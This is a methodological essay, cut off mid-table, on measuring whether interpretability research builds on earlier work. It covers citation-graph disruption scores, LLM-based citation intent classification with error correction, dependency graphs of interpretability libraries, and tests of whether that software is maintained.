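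5. Compare the scores with shuffled citation graphs. The shuffling should preserve publication dates and the number of citations each paper gives and receives. Park and colleagues recommend comparing each paper with its own average across the shuffled graphs, because shuffling leaves *Nk* almost unchanged and the overall averages can therefore look alike for uninteresting reasons. If a paper scores −0.20, and its shuffled scores average +0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, it is 2.5 standard deviations more consolidating than expected (these numbers are invented).

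Even that gap would be weak evidence of accumulation. In Huang and Xie's shuffled graphs, *Nj* was close to zero, because a paper with random citations seldom cites both another paper and that paper's references. Real papers on the same subject cite many of the same works whether or not they build on them, so nearly any field will look consolidating compared with a shuffled one. It is more informative to ask whether the gap widens as interpretability ages, and whether it is wider than in comparable fields.

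## Telling real use from passing mention in citations

Disruption scores depend only on which papers cite which, so a passing mention counts as much as a citation to the method a whole paper depends on. Citation intent classification tries to tell these apart by labelling each citation's purpose based on the citing sentence and, usually, some of the sentences around it. People can label a few hundred citations by hand, but covering a whole field requires software, which makes mistakes. The software also can't detect when one paper builds on another unless one of its labels means that.

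### What the existing labels can detect

Much of the research on this task uses two sets of hand-labelled citations. *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (2019) introduced one of them, SciCite, which contains 11,020 citations from computer science and medicine. Of these, 58% are background, 29% refer to a method and 13% compare results. The earlier finding that other papers cite interpretability research mostly as background is based on the same three categories. "Method" covers any use of a method, tool or dataset, so it doesn't distinguish running a library unchanged from improving it. No category clearly fits a citation to a finding that the citing paper relies on, so it would probably be labelled background.

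ACL-ARC is smaller, with 1,941 citations from 186 papers in computational linguistics, but it has six labels: background, motivation, uses, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. Extension matters most here, and only 72 of the citations have that label.

The citation service scite sorts citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. These labels describe the citing author's attitude, which is different from whether the citing work depends on the cited work. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a paper on merging models. The researchers cite the SAE study by Templeton and colleagues, among others, as evidence about how models represent features, and say in the next sentence that this motivates their new method. The label is "supporting", which is accurate, but it would be equally accurate if the researchers had noticed the agreement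 after finishing their work. Web of Science has a five-label scheme that adds "basis" and, as *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) explains, separates findings that agree from findings that conflict.

Schemes that track one kind of artifact are simpler. *Fine-Tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets for Citation Intention Classification* (2024) describes three labels for citations to models of the forces between atoms: used, extended and not used. This works well for a downloadable model, but a citation from a paper that relied only on a published finding about atoms would count as "not used".

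*How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco, 2026) comes closest to covering findings. It studies papers that combine language processing with social science. One of its seven labels is for citations that both support a claim and serve as the basis for what follows. In the paper's example, researchers cite evidence that people with depression use pronouns differently, and therefore keep pronouns in their data. If the evidence were wrong, that decision would no longer be justified.

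| Labels | Unchanged use | Extension | Reliance on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, method, result comparison | Yes | Mixed with use | No |
| Supporting, contrasting, mentioning | Mixed with agreement | Mixed with agreement | Mixed with agreement |
| Background, uses, extends | Yes | Yes | No |
| The seven labels of Sudharsan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as "basis" | Yes |

### How accurately language models assign the labels

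The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one, and 1 is perfect.

*Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve open-weight language models on a desktop computer. The best, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, scored 0.78 on SciCite and 0.61 on ACL-ARC with a few examples in its prompt. Further training on labelled citations raised these scores to 0.86 and 0.68.

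Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, asked whether a model could classify citations using information that is easier to collect, such as abstracts and author lists. They tested eight open-weight models on 92 citations from ACL-ARC and 1,466 from SciCite. On ACL-ARC, with no examples in the prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.62 when given only the citing sentence, 0.20 with only the abstracts and 0.15 with only the author lists. Every model did better with the citing sentence than without it, on both datasets. A study of interpretability therefore needs the full text of the citing works, including the web articles that databases handle badly.

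Labelling can take little computing time. Models that answer directly took a few hundredths of a second per citation. Models that reason first took 22 to 653 times as long as the fastest model and were no more accurate. Bezerra and Amancio estimate that labelling a million citations on one graphics processor would take about five hours with the fastest models and about 140 days with the slowest. Where hand-labelled examples exist, a small model trained on them is a better choice than any prompt they tried. Their best trained model scored 0.70 on ACL-ARC and 0.85 on SciCite, against 0.62 and 0.76 for the best prompt. The highest published scores they list, 0.76 and 0.90, come from *CiteFusion* (2024), which combines several trained models but was tested on a different selection of citations.

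Results on extension were poor despite these averages. In the ACL-ARC test, gpt-oss-20b recognised an extension in only 5 of 16 attempts. Those attempts covered four citations, each run through the model four times. The model also labelled more than half of the comparisons as background.

Bezerra and Amancio suspect that the models rely on surface cues, such as "unlike" or "we use", rather than on the argument. Across all eight models, accuracy was 64% on SciCite citations marked as central to the citing paper and 71% on the others. On ACL-ARC, accuracy fell from 56% in introductions to 27% in conclusions. These results are suggestive at best, because central citations may be harder to label, but they are a bad sign for anyone trying to find the citations that matter most.

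The models in both studies were small, and newer ones may do better. But part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. When Sudharsan and colleagues had people label about 1,000 citations, their agreement score was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A stronger model can also be consistently superficial. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, gave GPT-5 a footnote from a 1975 paper that credits one author with introducing a distinction and says two others "reiterated" it. One of those two, the sociologist Nigel Gilbert, later argued that the wording could be a veiled complaint that they had failed to give credit. GPT-5 labelled the citation "supplementary" in all 30 runs. Given the full papers and asked for other readings, it identified the same clues as Gilbert but more often read them as a description of the idea's history than as a rebuke.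 Changes to the prompt also shifted which readings it favoured. The same label in 30 runs is therefore weak evidence that the label is right, and automatic counts of criticism are probably too low.

Labeling mistakes also affect later calculations. *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (2025) filtered a citation network by predicted intent, and this changed which papers ranked as central. A main path through interpretability research would depend on the labels in the same way.

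### The foundation-model study

The best existing template for an interpretability study comes from research on how scientists use AI. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how many papers in all of science use foundation models, large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They listed 1,629 of these models and used Semantic Scholar to find 522,248 papers that cite them. They then extracted 1.43 million citations from the papers' text, each with three sentences of context.

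They then sorted the citations into three classes. "Background" citations only discuss a model. "Uses" means the citing researchers ran the model without changing its weights, and "extends" means they changed the weights, for example by fine-tuning (training the model further on their own data). The team tried specialised classifiers, rules based on a citation's position in the paper, and prompts containing the whole paper, but GPT-4.1-mini worked best when given only the three sentences. They prompted it to pretend to be the citing author and choose the statement that described what the author had done.

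To measure the errors, the team hand-labelled 100 citations for each class. The classifier had mistaken 2.8% of background citations for use and 1.8% for extension. Even these low rates matter because the team counted a paper as an adopter if any of its citations fell into either class. If the errors were independent, a paper that cited a model ten times without using it would have a 38% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter. The team therefore hand-labelled more citations from papers with 1 to 13 citing sentences, estimated the share of false adopters for each number of citing sentences, and subtracted them from the totals. They also gave extra weight to some papers to represent those whose text they couldn't obtain.

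After these corrections, 1.1% of all publications in 2024 used a foundation model unchanged and 0.3% customised one, while 2.5% cited one only as background. Counting every citing paper as an adopter would have overstated adoption by 160% over the previous five years. Using the uncorrected labels would have overstated adoption by 22% and customisation by 124%. The error is larger for customisation because real cases are rare, and mislabelling a small share of the many background citations can produce enough false cases to outnumber them. Counts of extensions in interpretability research are likely to have the same problem.

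The method misses papers that use a model without citing it, and papers that cite it once in the introduction and use it later without citing it again. The team didn't correct for adopters the classifier missed. They argue that there were few, because the average adopter had about three citing sentences that showed adoption, and the classifier would have had to miss all of them to miss the paper.

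An interpretability study could copy most of this design, replacing the list of foundation models with a list of interpretability works. But the three classes don't cover reliance on a finding. This is also harder to identify than a change to a model's weights, which a paper's text usually makes clear.

### A scheme for interpretability

Findings, methods and tools may accumulate at different rates, so they need separate labels. Marsh and colleagues and all the citing sentences below are invented.

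| Label | When it applies | Invented citing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a finding | The work relies on an earlier result being true | "Since Marsh et al. found that the middle layers store facts about people, we edited only those layers." |
| Applies a method | The researchers used an earlier technique more or less unchanged | "We located the relevant heads with the patching procedure of Marsh et al." |
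| Loads an artifact | They ran released code, data or weights | "We passed each prompt through the dictionary that Marsh et al. released." |
| Extends | They improved or added to earlier work | "We add a second training stage to the SAE of Marsh et al. to recover rare features." |
| Refutes | They give evidence against an earlier result | "The circuit of Marsh et al. fails on prompts longer than 20 words." |
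| Mentions | Anything else | "Several groups have studied how models recall facts (Marsh et al., 2024)." |

A paper builds on earlier work if it assumes, applies, loads or extends that work. Refutations belong in a separate total because they show that people are checking earlier results rather than relying on them. Successful replications also belong in a count of their own, but the scheme has no label for them.

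Many citations will be hard to label. Suppose a paper says: "Marsh et al. found the same features in every layer. We therefore trained one SAE for all layers." The first sentence alone looks like a mention, but the second shows that the design depends on the finding. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) describes a real case in which only the sentence before the citation revealed that a paper's data came from the cited work. Labellers should therefore see the whole paragraph and the abstract, as Sudharsan and colleagues' annotators did. A useful test for real use is whether the researchers would have had to change their method or conclusions if the finding were false. "Our results agree with Marsh et al." fails that test, so it is a mention, although scite would probably call it supporting.

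"We trained an SAE as in Marsh et al., with a larger batch size" is an application, because the change is trivial. "We steered the model with a feature from the dictionary of Marsh et al." both applies a method and loads an artifact, so it should get both labels but count once in the total. "Our probe outperforms the probe of Marsh et al." is harder to classify, because the researchers ran the older method only to show that theirs was better. The best solution is to mark such comparisons and report the total with and without them.

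Labellers need a strict rule for criticism, because a sentence like "Marsh et al. tested their circuit on a single type of prompt" might be a neutral description or a complaint. If the "refutes" label requires evidence against the cited result, labellers will miss some veiled criticism but agree with one another more often.

It also helps to judge all of a paper's citations to the same work together. Sudharsan and colleagues measured agreement of 0.84 between two researchers who read every citation a paper made to a work and rated from 1 to 5 how deeply the paper engaged with it. That isn't strictly comparable with the 0.60 for single citations, because the scales differ, but it suggests that people find the overall relationship easier to judge. Checking the code can settle some remaining doubts about whether researchers loaded an artifact.

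### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Suppose a classifier marks 30% of the citations in a set of interpretability papers as building on earlier work. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Comparison with hand labels gives a sensitivity of 0.75, meaning that it recognises 75% of the citations that really build on the cited work. Its specificity is 0.85, so it wrongly marks 15% of the rest. If *p* is the observed rate and *θ* the true one, then

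*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge other text:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

The true rate is 25%, which means that 100 of every 400 citations build on earlier work. The classifier would find 75 of those and wrongly add 45 of the other 300, for a total of 120, or 30%. Removing only the false positives, as Trišović and colleagues did, would leave 75, or 19%. They could reasonably ignore missed cases because adoption was rare and the classifier had several chances to detect most adopters. Ignoring missed cases would be a mistake for single citations when a quarter of them build on earlier work.

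The error rates are estimates too. If the specificity of 0.85 comes from 150 hand-labelled citations that don't build on the cited work, its standard error is about 0.03. A specificity of 0.82 would imply a true rate of 21%, and 0.88 would imply 29%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) included this uncertainty in its confidence intervals by resampling both its papers and its error rates 10,000 times. It also assumed that error rates measured on pairs involving AI-written reviews would hold for pairs written by humans, an assumption it described as untested.

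The same assumption can distort comparisons between fields. Suppose that in a baseline field the classifier also has a sensitivity of 0.75 but a specificity of 0.95, perhaps because researchers there state plainly what they used. It marks 26% of that field's citations as building on earlier work.

| Invented example | Interpretability | Baseline field |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 30% | 26% |
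| Corrected with interpretability's error rates | 25% | 18% |
| Corrected with each field's own error rates | 25% | 30% |

Correcting the baseline field's figures with its own error rates puts it ahead of interpretability. The raw figures wrongly put interpretability ahead, and applying the same correction to both fields widens that false gap.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens with real data, using one language model to judge two others' answers to biology questions. The denominator in the formula above, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. The smaller the denominator, the more the formula magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

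Each field needs its own hand-labelled sample, with enough examples of the rarer labels, because citing habits and classifier performance can differ between fields. *Multitask Learning for Citation Purpose Classification* (2021) reports that vocabulary was a weak guide to citation purpose across disciplines, which differ in their terms and citing habits. On the related task of recognising which sentences need a citation, *CiteWorth* (2021) found that performance varied considerably between fields. Interpretability and its baseline fields are all part of machine learning, so the differences between them may be smaller, but a study has to measure them to know.

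Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ is usually more stable when the classifier performs badly. PPI++ starts with the rate in the hand-labelled sample, then adjusts it based on how often the classifier assigns the label in that sample and in the full set. It also needs separate hand labels for each group.

### When AI writes the citing sentence

Error rates can also change over time, and AI-assisted writing is a likely cause. Liu and colleagues studied this using 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025. They removed each citing sentence and used six language models to write a replacement and choose what to cite. Each model was given the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title and the number of works to cite. Another model then labelled the human and AI versions as supporting, contrasting with or mentioning the cited work.

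Human authors wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. They wrote supporting citations 21% of the time. Five of the six models did so more often, one of them 41% of the time. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases.

The models also tended to choose older and more famous works. The works they cited for contrast were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones humans cited for contrast. Humans cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of cases, but no model did so in more than 1.6%.

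Three people labelled a sample of the human sentences and the sentences GPT-5.1 wrote to replace them. By majority vote, contrasting citations fell from 26% in the human sentences to 18% in GPT-5.1's, and supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%. The difference in tone therefore doesn't seem to come from the model that assigned the labels. Letting GPT-5.1 search the web made almost no difference.

This experiment did not measure how published papers have changed. Researchers who write with AI often choose their own references and edit the draft, and some of the models were already old by late 2026. Still, the results are a reason to distrust trends that span the period when AI-assisted writing spread. Fewer contrasting citations could look like growing agreement within interpretability, and older references could look like longer-lasting results, even if researchers built on earlier work no more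 than before.

The correction doesn't remove this problem if the error rates are out of date. Suppose the true rate in the invented example stays at 25%, but AI-drafted papers describe passing citations more warmly, and the classifier's specificity falls from 0.85 to 0.80. The observed rate rises from 30% to about 34%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimate of 31% instead of 25%.

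A study of trends therefore needs new hand-labelled samples for each period, with at least one from before 2023. The labellers shouldn't know the year, and they should look for what the researchers did and ignore how warmly they described it. Methods sections are the best place to look, because the name of the dictionary the researchers loaded and the layer they used are evidence that doesn't depend on tone.

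## Mapping which projects depend on which interpretability libraries

Researchers may name the library they used in their methods section, but their code is better evidence, because it can't run without the packages it depends on. In a dependency graph, each node is a software project, and each link runs from a project to a package it depends on.

### The layers of the stack

Two general-purpose libraries are at the bottom of the dependency map: PyTorch, which builds and runs neural networks, and Hugging Face Transformers, which loads published models into PyTorch. Most AI research code needs them, so depending on them is not evidence that interpretability research builds on itself.

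The next layer gives researchers access to activations. TransformerLens, whose repository dates from August 2022 according to the software database Ecosyste.ms, originally reimplemented each model in a common format. nnsight works on the original model instead. Dumas (2025) describes the trade-off in *nnterp*. A reimplementation gives every model the same interface, but someone has to adapt it to each architecture, and its numbers can differ from the original's. Using the original avoids both problems but leaves researchers with a different layout for each model. *pyvene* (2024) introduced a third library, in which researchers describe interventions in a configuration format.

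SAELens trains and loads dictionaries. TransformerLens briefly had its own code for attaching SAEs to models, but Meyer announced the code's removal in *TransformerLens 2.0* and directed users to SAELens. At a higher level, circuit-tracer finds circuits made of transcoder features, and the website Neuronpedia lets people browse features and trace circuits without writing code.

| Software | Builds on | Required or optional | Date |
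|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3.1.0 | PyTorch, Transformers | Required | April 2026 |
| nnsight 0.6.3 | PyTorch, Transformers | Required | March 2026 |
| pyvene 0.1.8 | PyTorch, Transformers | Required | May 2025 |
| SAELens 6.43.0 | TransformerLens, Transformers | Listed as dependencies, but its SAEs also run without TransformerLens | May 2026 |
| circuit-tracer 0.5.0 | TransformerLens or nnsight | TransformerLens by default, nnsight for some models | May 2026 |
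| Neuronpedia | SAELens, circuit-tracer, nnsight | All in use, nnsight only for some models | January 2026 |

The first four rows rely on DepScope, a site that tracks software packages. Its list of nnsight's dependencies has 18 entries, but the library needs only 12 of them to run. The other six are for testing or optional features. The SAELens list doesn't mark which entries are optional. According to Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation, the library's SAEs are ordinary PyTorch modules, which also work with nnsight or with Transformers alone.

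The link between *circuit-tracer* and TransformerLens is unusually close. By default, the main class in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a subclass of the TransformerLens model class, so researchers can intervene on it exactly as they would in TransformerLens. The package's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, describes the nnsight option as slower and still experimental, although Gemma 3 models require it. The source for Neuronpedia is a post on its own blog, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026).

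### Building the graph

Dependencies that developers declare are the easiest to collect. A Python project usually lists its requirements in a manifest, a file such as requirements.txt or pyproject.toml. It may also have a lock file, which records the exact version of every installed package, including packages that only its dependencies need. On Ecosyste.ms, the manifest for auto-circuit, a library for finding circuits, is short and includes TransformerLens, while the lock file has 163 entries. Treating all of those as direct dependencies would create many false links. Counting build tools as dependencies would add more. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / alan-cooney / TransformerLens* page lists 256 dependencies for one person's copy of TransformerLens, including scripts that only fetch the code or publish web pages.

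Manifests miss many notebooks, the documents in which researchers mix code with notes. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, for example, installs TransformerLens straight from GitHub and then imports it. Finding these cases requires scanning the code. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) studied 323 GitHub projects that reuse pretrained models, and identified such projects by looking for an import statement together with a call that loads a model. The same rule would suit TransformerLens, because it would exclude projects where the import is only left over from an abandoned experiment.

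The search terms have to cover old names as well as new ones. TransformerLens used to be called EasyTransformer, and the loading call now recommended in its README differs from the one in most existing code. One package name can also be linked to several repositories. Version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer on PyPI came from a personal GitHub account, but the citation on its PyPI page is for Decode Research's repository, and the paper by Hanna and colleagues lists a third address. Someone has to check whether these are versions of one project before counting its dependents.

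The next step is to find indirect dependents. If a study uses a circuit finder that requires TransformerLens, the study depends on TransformerLens indirectly, even if the study's manifest doesn't list it. Software can find these cases by following dependencies from package to package until there are no more. It should do this once with only required dependencies and again with optional ones included, because the second graph may be much larger.

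Copied code is the hardest to find because a project's manifest doesn't have to list where copied files came from. Transluce, an AI research organisation, adapted circuit-tracer's interactive display for its own circuit library and credits it in the README. One way to detect copies is to strip out comments and variable names, split the remaining code into short overlapping runs, and search for the same runs in other repositories. A person then has to check the matches, since two projects may both have copied a third.

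When a project reuses only a library's design, there is no matching code to find. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) introduces a library whose intervention interface is modelled on nnsight's but which doesn't depend on nnsight, so the connection is visible only in the paper. Private use is equally hard to see. A package list from the University of Maryland, Baltimore includes a copy of TransformerLens installed from a local folder, which no public list of dependents would show.

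### What dependents, downloads, forks and stars measure

GitHub's list of dependents counts public repositories whose manifests or lock files name a package. It can include abandoned projects and student exercises, and similar lists contain errors. In mid-2024, Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* page for tuned-lens, a tool for reading a model's predictions layer by layer, gave a total of one dependent repository but listed six. Two of the six, including an application to the MATS research training programme, matched only because saved experiment logs listed tuned-lens as an installed package.

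Dependent counts also include repositories that are no longer active. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* page for Lucid, an older interpretability library, listed 126 dependent repositories in May 2024, about three years after Lucid's last release. The first on the list was a university course project. A count is weak evidence that anyone still builds on a library unless it is restricted to repositories with recent activity.

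Downloads measure how often computers fetch a package, which can far exceed the number of people who choose to use it. Many projects run automated builds that reinstall their dependencies each time someone changes the code. A hypothetical project that tests each change on four versions of Python and makes ten changes a week could download a library 40 times a week without the library gaining a user. The counts on pepy.tech's *transformers-interpret* page include this traffic. One version of that library had about 38,700 downloads in a quarter, yet the whole package had only 4,498 in the latest 30 days. Automated builds are a more likely cause of that drop than thousands of researchers losing interest at the same time.

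A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. Its owner may plan to improve the code or may never touch it again. A star is a bookmark. According to the *Apache Grails* page on the Linux Foundation's LFX Insights, people can inflate star counts, and automated or bulk actions can generate forks. Low numbers can also mislead. LFX Insights rates one project's visibility as very low even though 3.7 million repositories depend on its package.

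Star counts are a particularly poor guide to whether research builds on earlier work. In Ecosyste.ms' November 2025 topic listing for mechanistic interpretability, the repository with the second-most stars is a reading list, while a replication of *Toy Models of Superposition* has none.

### The best available counts

In a 2025 comment on Manifund, a site where people fund projects, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote that more than 500 public GitHub repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. This is the most useful figure for the library, but it is only a rough guide, because Ali was supporting a funding request and gave no method. The names are better evidence, because they show that several organisations outside the library's own group used it.

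An unknown share of the 500 is coursework. ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, teaches interpretability with TransformerLens, and every student who publishes the exercises can add a dependent. These students may later build on the library in their own research, but the exercises are not research.

Nobody appears to have published a newer count of TransformerLens's dependents. The available counts for other libraries are old and very low. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org : nnsight* page listed two dependent packages and one dependent repository in June 2024. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org : pyvene* page listed 732 stars and 82 forks but only one dependent package. That one dependent put pyvene in the top 10% of PyPI packages on this measure. Dependent packages include only code that developers have published for others to install, and most research code is never published that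 way, so these figures don't mean that TransformerLens is hundreds of times more influential than nnsight or pyvene.

More recent download figures, from DepScope's package pages in spring 2026, show 19,350 downloads a week for *transformer-lens*, 18,241 for *sae-lens*, 6,807 for *nnsight* and 1,004 for *pyvene*. SAELens had grown from 2,577 downloads a month in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org : sae-lens* page, though some of the increase may come from automated builds.

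The first two figures also overlap. If installing SAELens normally also fetches TransformerLens, up to 94% of TransformerLens downloads could come from SAELens installs. The true share is probably lower, because many computers already have a copy of TransformerLens. Even so, adding the two figures could count the same users twice, and the figures don't show that the libraries have separate groups of users.

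### A small worked example

Suppose a group releases an invented library called Lens, and six projects come to depend on it.

| Invented project | Needs | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary library | Lens | The Lens group |
| Probing study | Lens | Outside |
| Circuit finder | Lens and the dictionary library | Outside |
| Feature browser | Dictionary library | The Lens group |
| Bias study | Circuit finder | Outside |
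| Medical study | Feature browser | Outside |

The dictionary library, the probing study and the circuit finder depend directly on Lens, and the other three projects depend on it indirectly. The circuit finder reaches Lens by two routes but counts once, as a direct dependent.

Depth is the number of links in the longest dependency chain that ends at Lens. The medical study depends on the feature browser, which depends on the dictionary library, which depends on Lens, so the depth is 3. People outside the Lens group own four of the six dependents, or 67%.

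A second invented library has 60 direct dependents, 48 of which belong to its own group, and no indirect ones. Its raw total is ten times as high as Lens's, but its depth is 1 and its outside share is 20%. Lens is better evidence of accumulation because outsiders have built on it and other outsiders have built on their work. Each new class of students also raises raw totals but seldom raises depth, because hardly anyone depends on a student's exercise. Exercises also raise the outside share, so it is best to remove them before calculating it.

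A group can increase depth by splitting its own software into several packages. Counting only the links that cross from one group to another prevents this. The medical study's chain then has one link, because the Lens group owns everything else in it. The bias study's chain has two, one from the bias study to the circuit finder (assuming different outsiders own them) and one from the circuit finder to the Lens group's software. The depth between groups is therefore 2.

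The real stack has a chain of the same length. Neuronpedia uses circuit-tracer, which uses TransformerLens. Anthropic credits circuit-tracer to two members of its fellowship programme and the Neuronpedia integration to Decode Research, so both links connect different groups. The chain through SAELens has only one such link, because SAELens and Neuronpedia belong to the same organisation. Even the groups on either side of that link overlap, since the recommended citations for SAELens and TransformerLens both list Joseph Bloom as an author. This overlap would not show up in a comparison of GitHub account names.

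### Overlapping libraries

New interpretability libraries often come with a complaint that existing tools are scattered across too many packages. The preprint *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that combines scores for how much each part of the input matters with explanations based on concepts found in activations, and says that existing software often splits these capabilities across packages. The GitHub page for the *InterpKit* library describes the tooling as "fragmented". *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces a library, says that researchers have to stitch together separate implementations to analyse circuits.

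Some of this is duplicated effort. InterpKit's developer wrote new code to load SAE weights, which SAELens could already do, and advertises the lack of a SAELens dependency as a feature. AI has also made duplication easier. According to PyPI's *IRTK* page, the library has more than 170 analysis modules inspired by TransformerLens and was "initially vibe-coded by Opus", meaning that one of Anthropic's models wrote the first version. This wastes less human labour, but users are still split between tools whose results may not be comparable.

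There is also a reasonable case for replacing the older libraries. Poupart built TDHook for models that don't fit TransformerLens, such as agents trained by reinforcement learning and systems made of several networks. TDHook has only two dependencies and takes up about half as much disk space as TransformerLens. The complaint about TransformerLens's reimplemented models also seems justified, because version 3 wraps the Hugging Face originals instead. But most of the evidence for the new libraries comes from their developers. Poupart acknowledges choosing the features in the comparison table to highlight TDHook's strengths.

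Some overlapping libraries work with existing ones instead of starting again. Dumas's nnterp gives nnsight a standard interface, and Neuronpedia uses both. InterpKit accepts models already loaded in TransformerLens. Developers can also bring experience from an earlier library without reusing its code. Gabriele Sarti, one of Interpreto's authors, was also the first author of the 2023 paper on Inseq, an earlier library for explaining generated text.

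On this evidence, nnterp is accumulation, TDHook is a plausible replacement for a particular kind of work, and much of InterpKit looks like duplication. Users' later choices would be a better test than the libraries' descriptions. Researchers could compare successive releases of outside projects and record when one drops an old library and adopts a new one. Such changes should be common enough to study, since earlier research that Banyongrakkul and colleagues review found that 30% to 41% of projects had removed at least one library. If outside projects switch to TDHook and other work comes to depend on those projects, the replacement was worthwhile. A new library that only its maker's projects depend on probably duplicated existing work.

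## Measuring whether interpretability software is maintained or abandoned

A library can have hundreds of dependents and no active maintainer. It can keep working for a while, but eventually a new version of PyTorch or Transformers breaks it, or a model comes out that it can't load. If this happens to most interpretability software, researchers have to keep rebuilding their tools, and a dependency map mostly shows what they used to build on.

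### Five states and how to tell them apart

Most studies call a project abandoned once it has gone a set number of months without a commit (a recorded change to its code). The cutoff greatly affects how many projects count as abandoned. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) tried different cutoffs on 18,030 scientific software projects. All of them counted as abandoned with a one-month cutoff, compared with 8,010 with a 36-month cutoff.

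Software can also go a long time without updates because it is finished. *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) describes imurmurhash, a package that implements one fixed algorithm. It has had no updates for 11 years, but it has 23.6 million users and a maintainer who still replies to them. When one user suggested that everybody stop using it, the maintainer answered that there was nothing to update.

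The criteria below separate five states. A project belongs in the first row that fits it.

| State | Test |
|---|---|
| Replaced by a successor | The maintainers direct users to another named library |
| Abandoned | The maintainers have archived the project (made it read-only) or announced that they have stopped; or it fails the running test after 24 months with no human commits and no replies to issues |
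| Active | A person has changed the main code in the last 6 months, and the maintainers have answered an issue or published a release in the last 12 |
| Finished but working | It isn't active, but it passes the running test |
| Dormant | It isn't active and fails the running test, but the silence is shorter or a maintainer still replies |

For the running test, someone installs the library in a clean environment with the current version of Transformers and runs its introductory example, first on a model it was written for and then on a recent one. The two results are recorded separately because a library that still works on GPT-2 but can't load a 2026 model is useful for repeating old experiments but not much use for new ones. Few interpretability libraries can be finished in the way imurmurhash is, because the software they depend on keeps changing. For example, a commit message in *A library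 for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a mirror of the TransformerLens code, records a fix for a setting that version 5 of Transformers had removed.

"Replaced" needs its own row because it is so common. *MALTA* (2026) cites a survey in which the two main reasons developers gave for archiving a project were that alternatives had superseded it and that it had evolved into a successor. A field loses much less when it moves to a better library than when its library stops working.

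The cutoffs in the table are judgement calls, so a study should report its results under several sets of cutoffs. *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases* (Modrzejewski, Rokita and Neumann, 2026) did this for 56 audio libraries used in machine learning. It classed a library as dormant if it had no commits for a year, in maintenance if it had fewer than a quarter as many commits in the past year as in its busiest year, and active otherwise. Nine were active, 32 in maintenance and 15 dormant. Only 33 of the 56 kept the same label under all six combinations of time window and threshold tested.

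Commits can also give a false impression of recovery. In *Beyond the Grave*, 750 projects seemed to have revived, but in 11.5% of them the new activity came only from bots or amounted to five commits or fewer. Average time to resolve an issue is no better a guide. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found that the busiest tool in their sample averaged 173 days across 903 issues. Another active tool took about an hour but had closed only one issue. The share of recent issues that get any reply is probably more informative.

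People also call software abandoned without applying any test. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-interpretability*, a copy of a community reading list, describes the interpretability library Graphpatch as "promising but abandoned". This is one curator's opinion, though it may well be right. It is also hard to find out later why work on a project paused. The student coders who examined the 750 revived projects couldn't tell why in 52.5% of the cases they could assess. Where they could tell, work had paused because the project had reached a planned milestone or stable version in 156 cases, and because a paper or thesis had ended in only 29. Interpretability has only a few dozen libraries, so asking the maintainers would take little effort.

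### Why young libraries are unfinished observations

The share of libraries still active makes a young field look better than it is, because many of its libraries haven't had time to fail. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, corrects for this by treating the lifespan of each active library as right-censored, meaning that only its minimum is known. For example, a two-year-old library that is still active has a lifespan of at least two years.

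The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the usual method for estimating how long libraries stay active. For each age at which some libraries go inactive, let *n* be the number still active and under observation just before that age, and *d* the number that go inactive at that age. The share that stays active is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying the shares for all ages up to and including a given age gives the estimated probability that a library stays active beyond it.

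Suppose a study follows 20 libraries. Four go inactive at 12 months. Eight of the remaining 16 are only 18 months old, so the study can't follow them further. Of the other eight, three go inactive at 24 months.

| Age (invented example) | Under observation | Go inactive | Share that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 4 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
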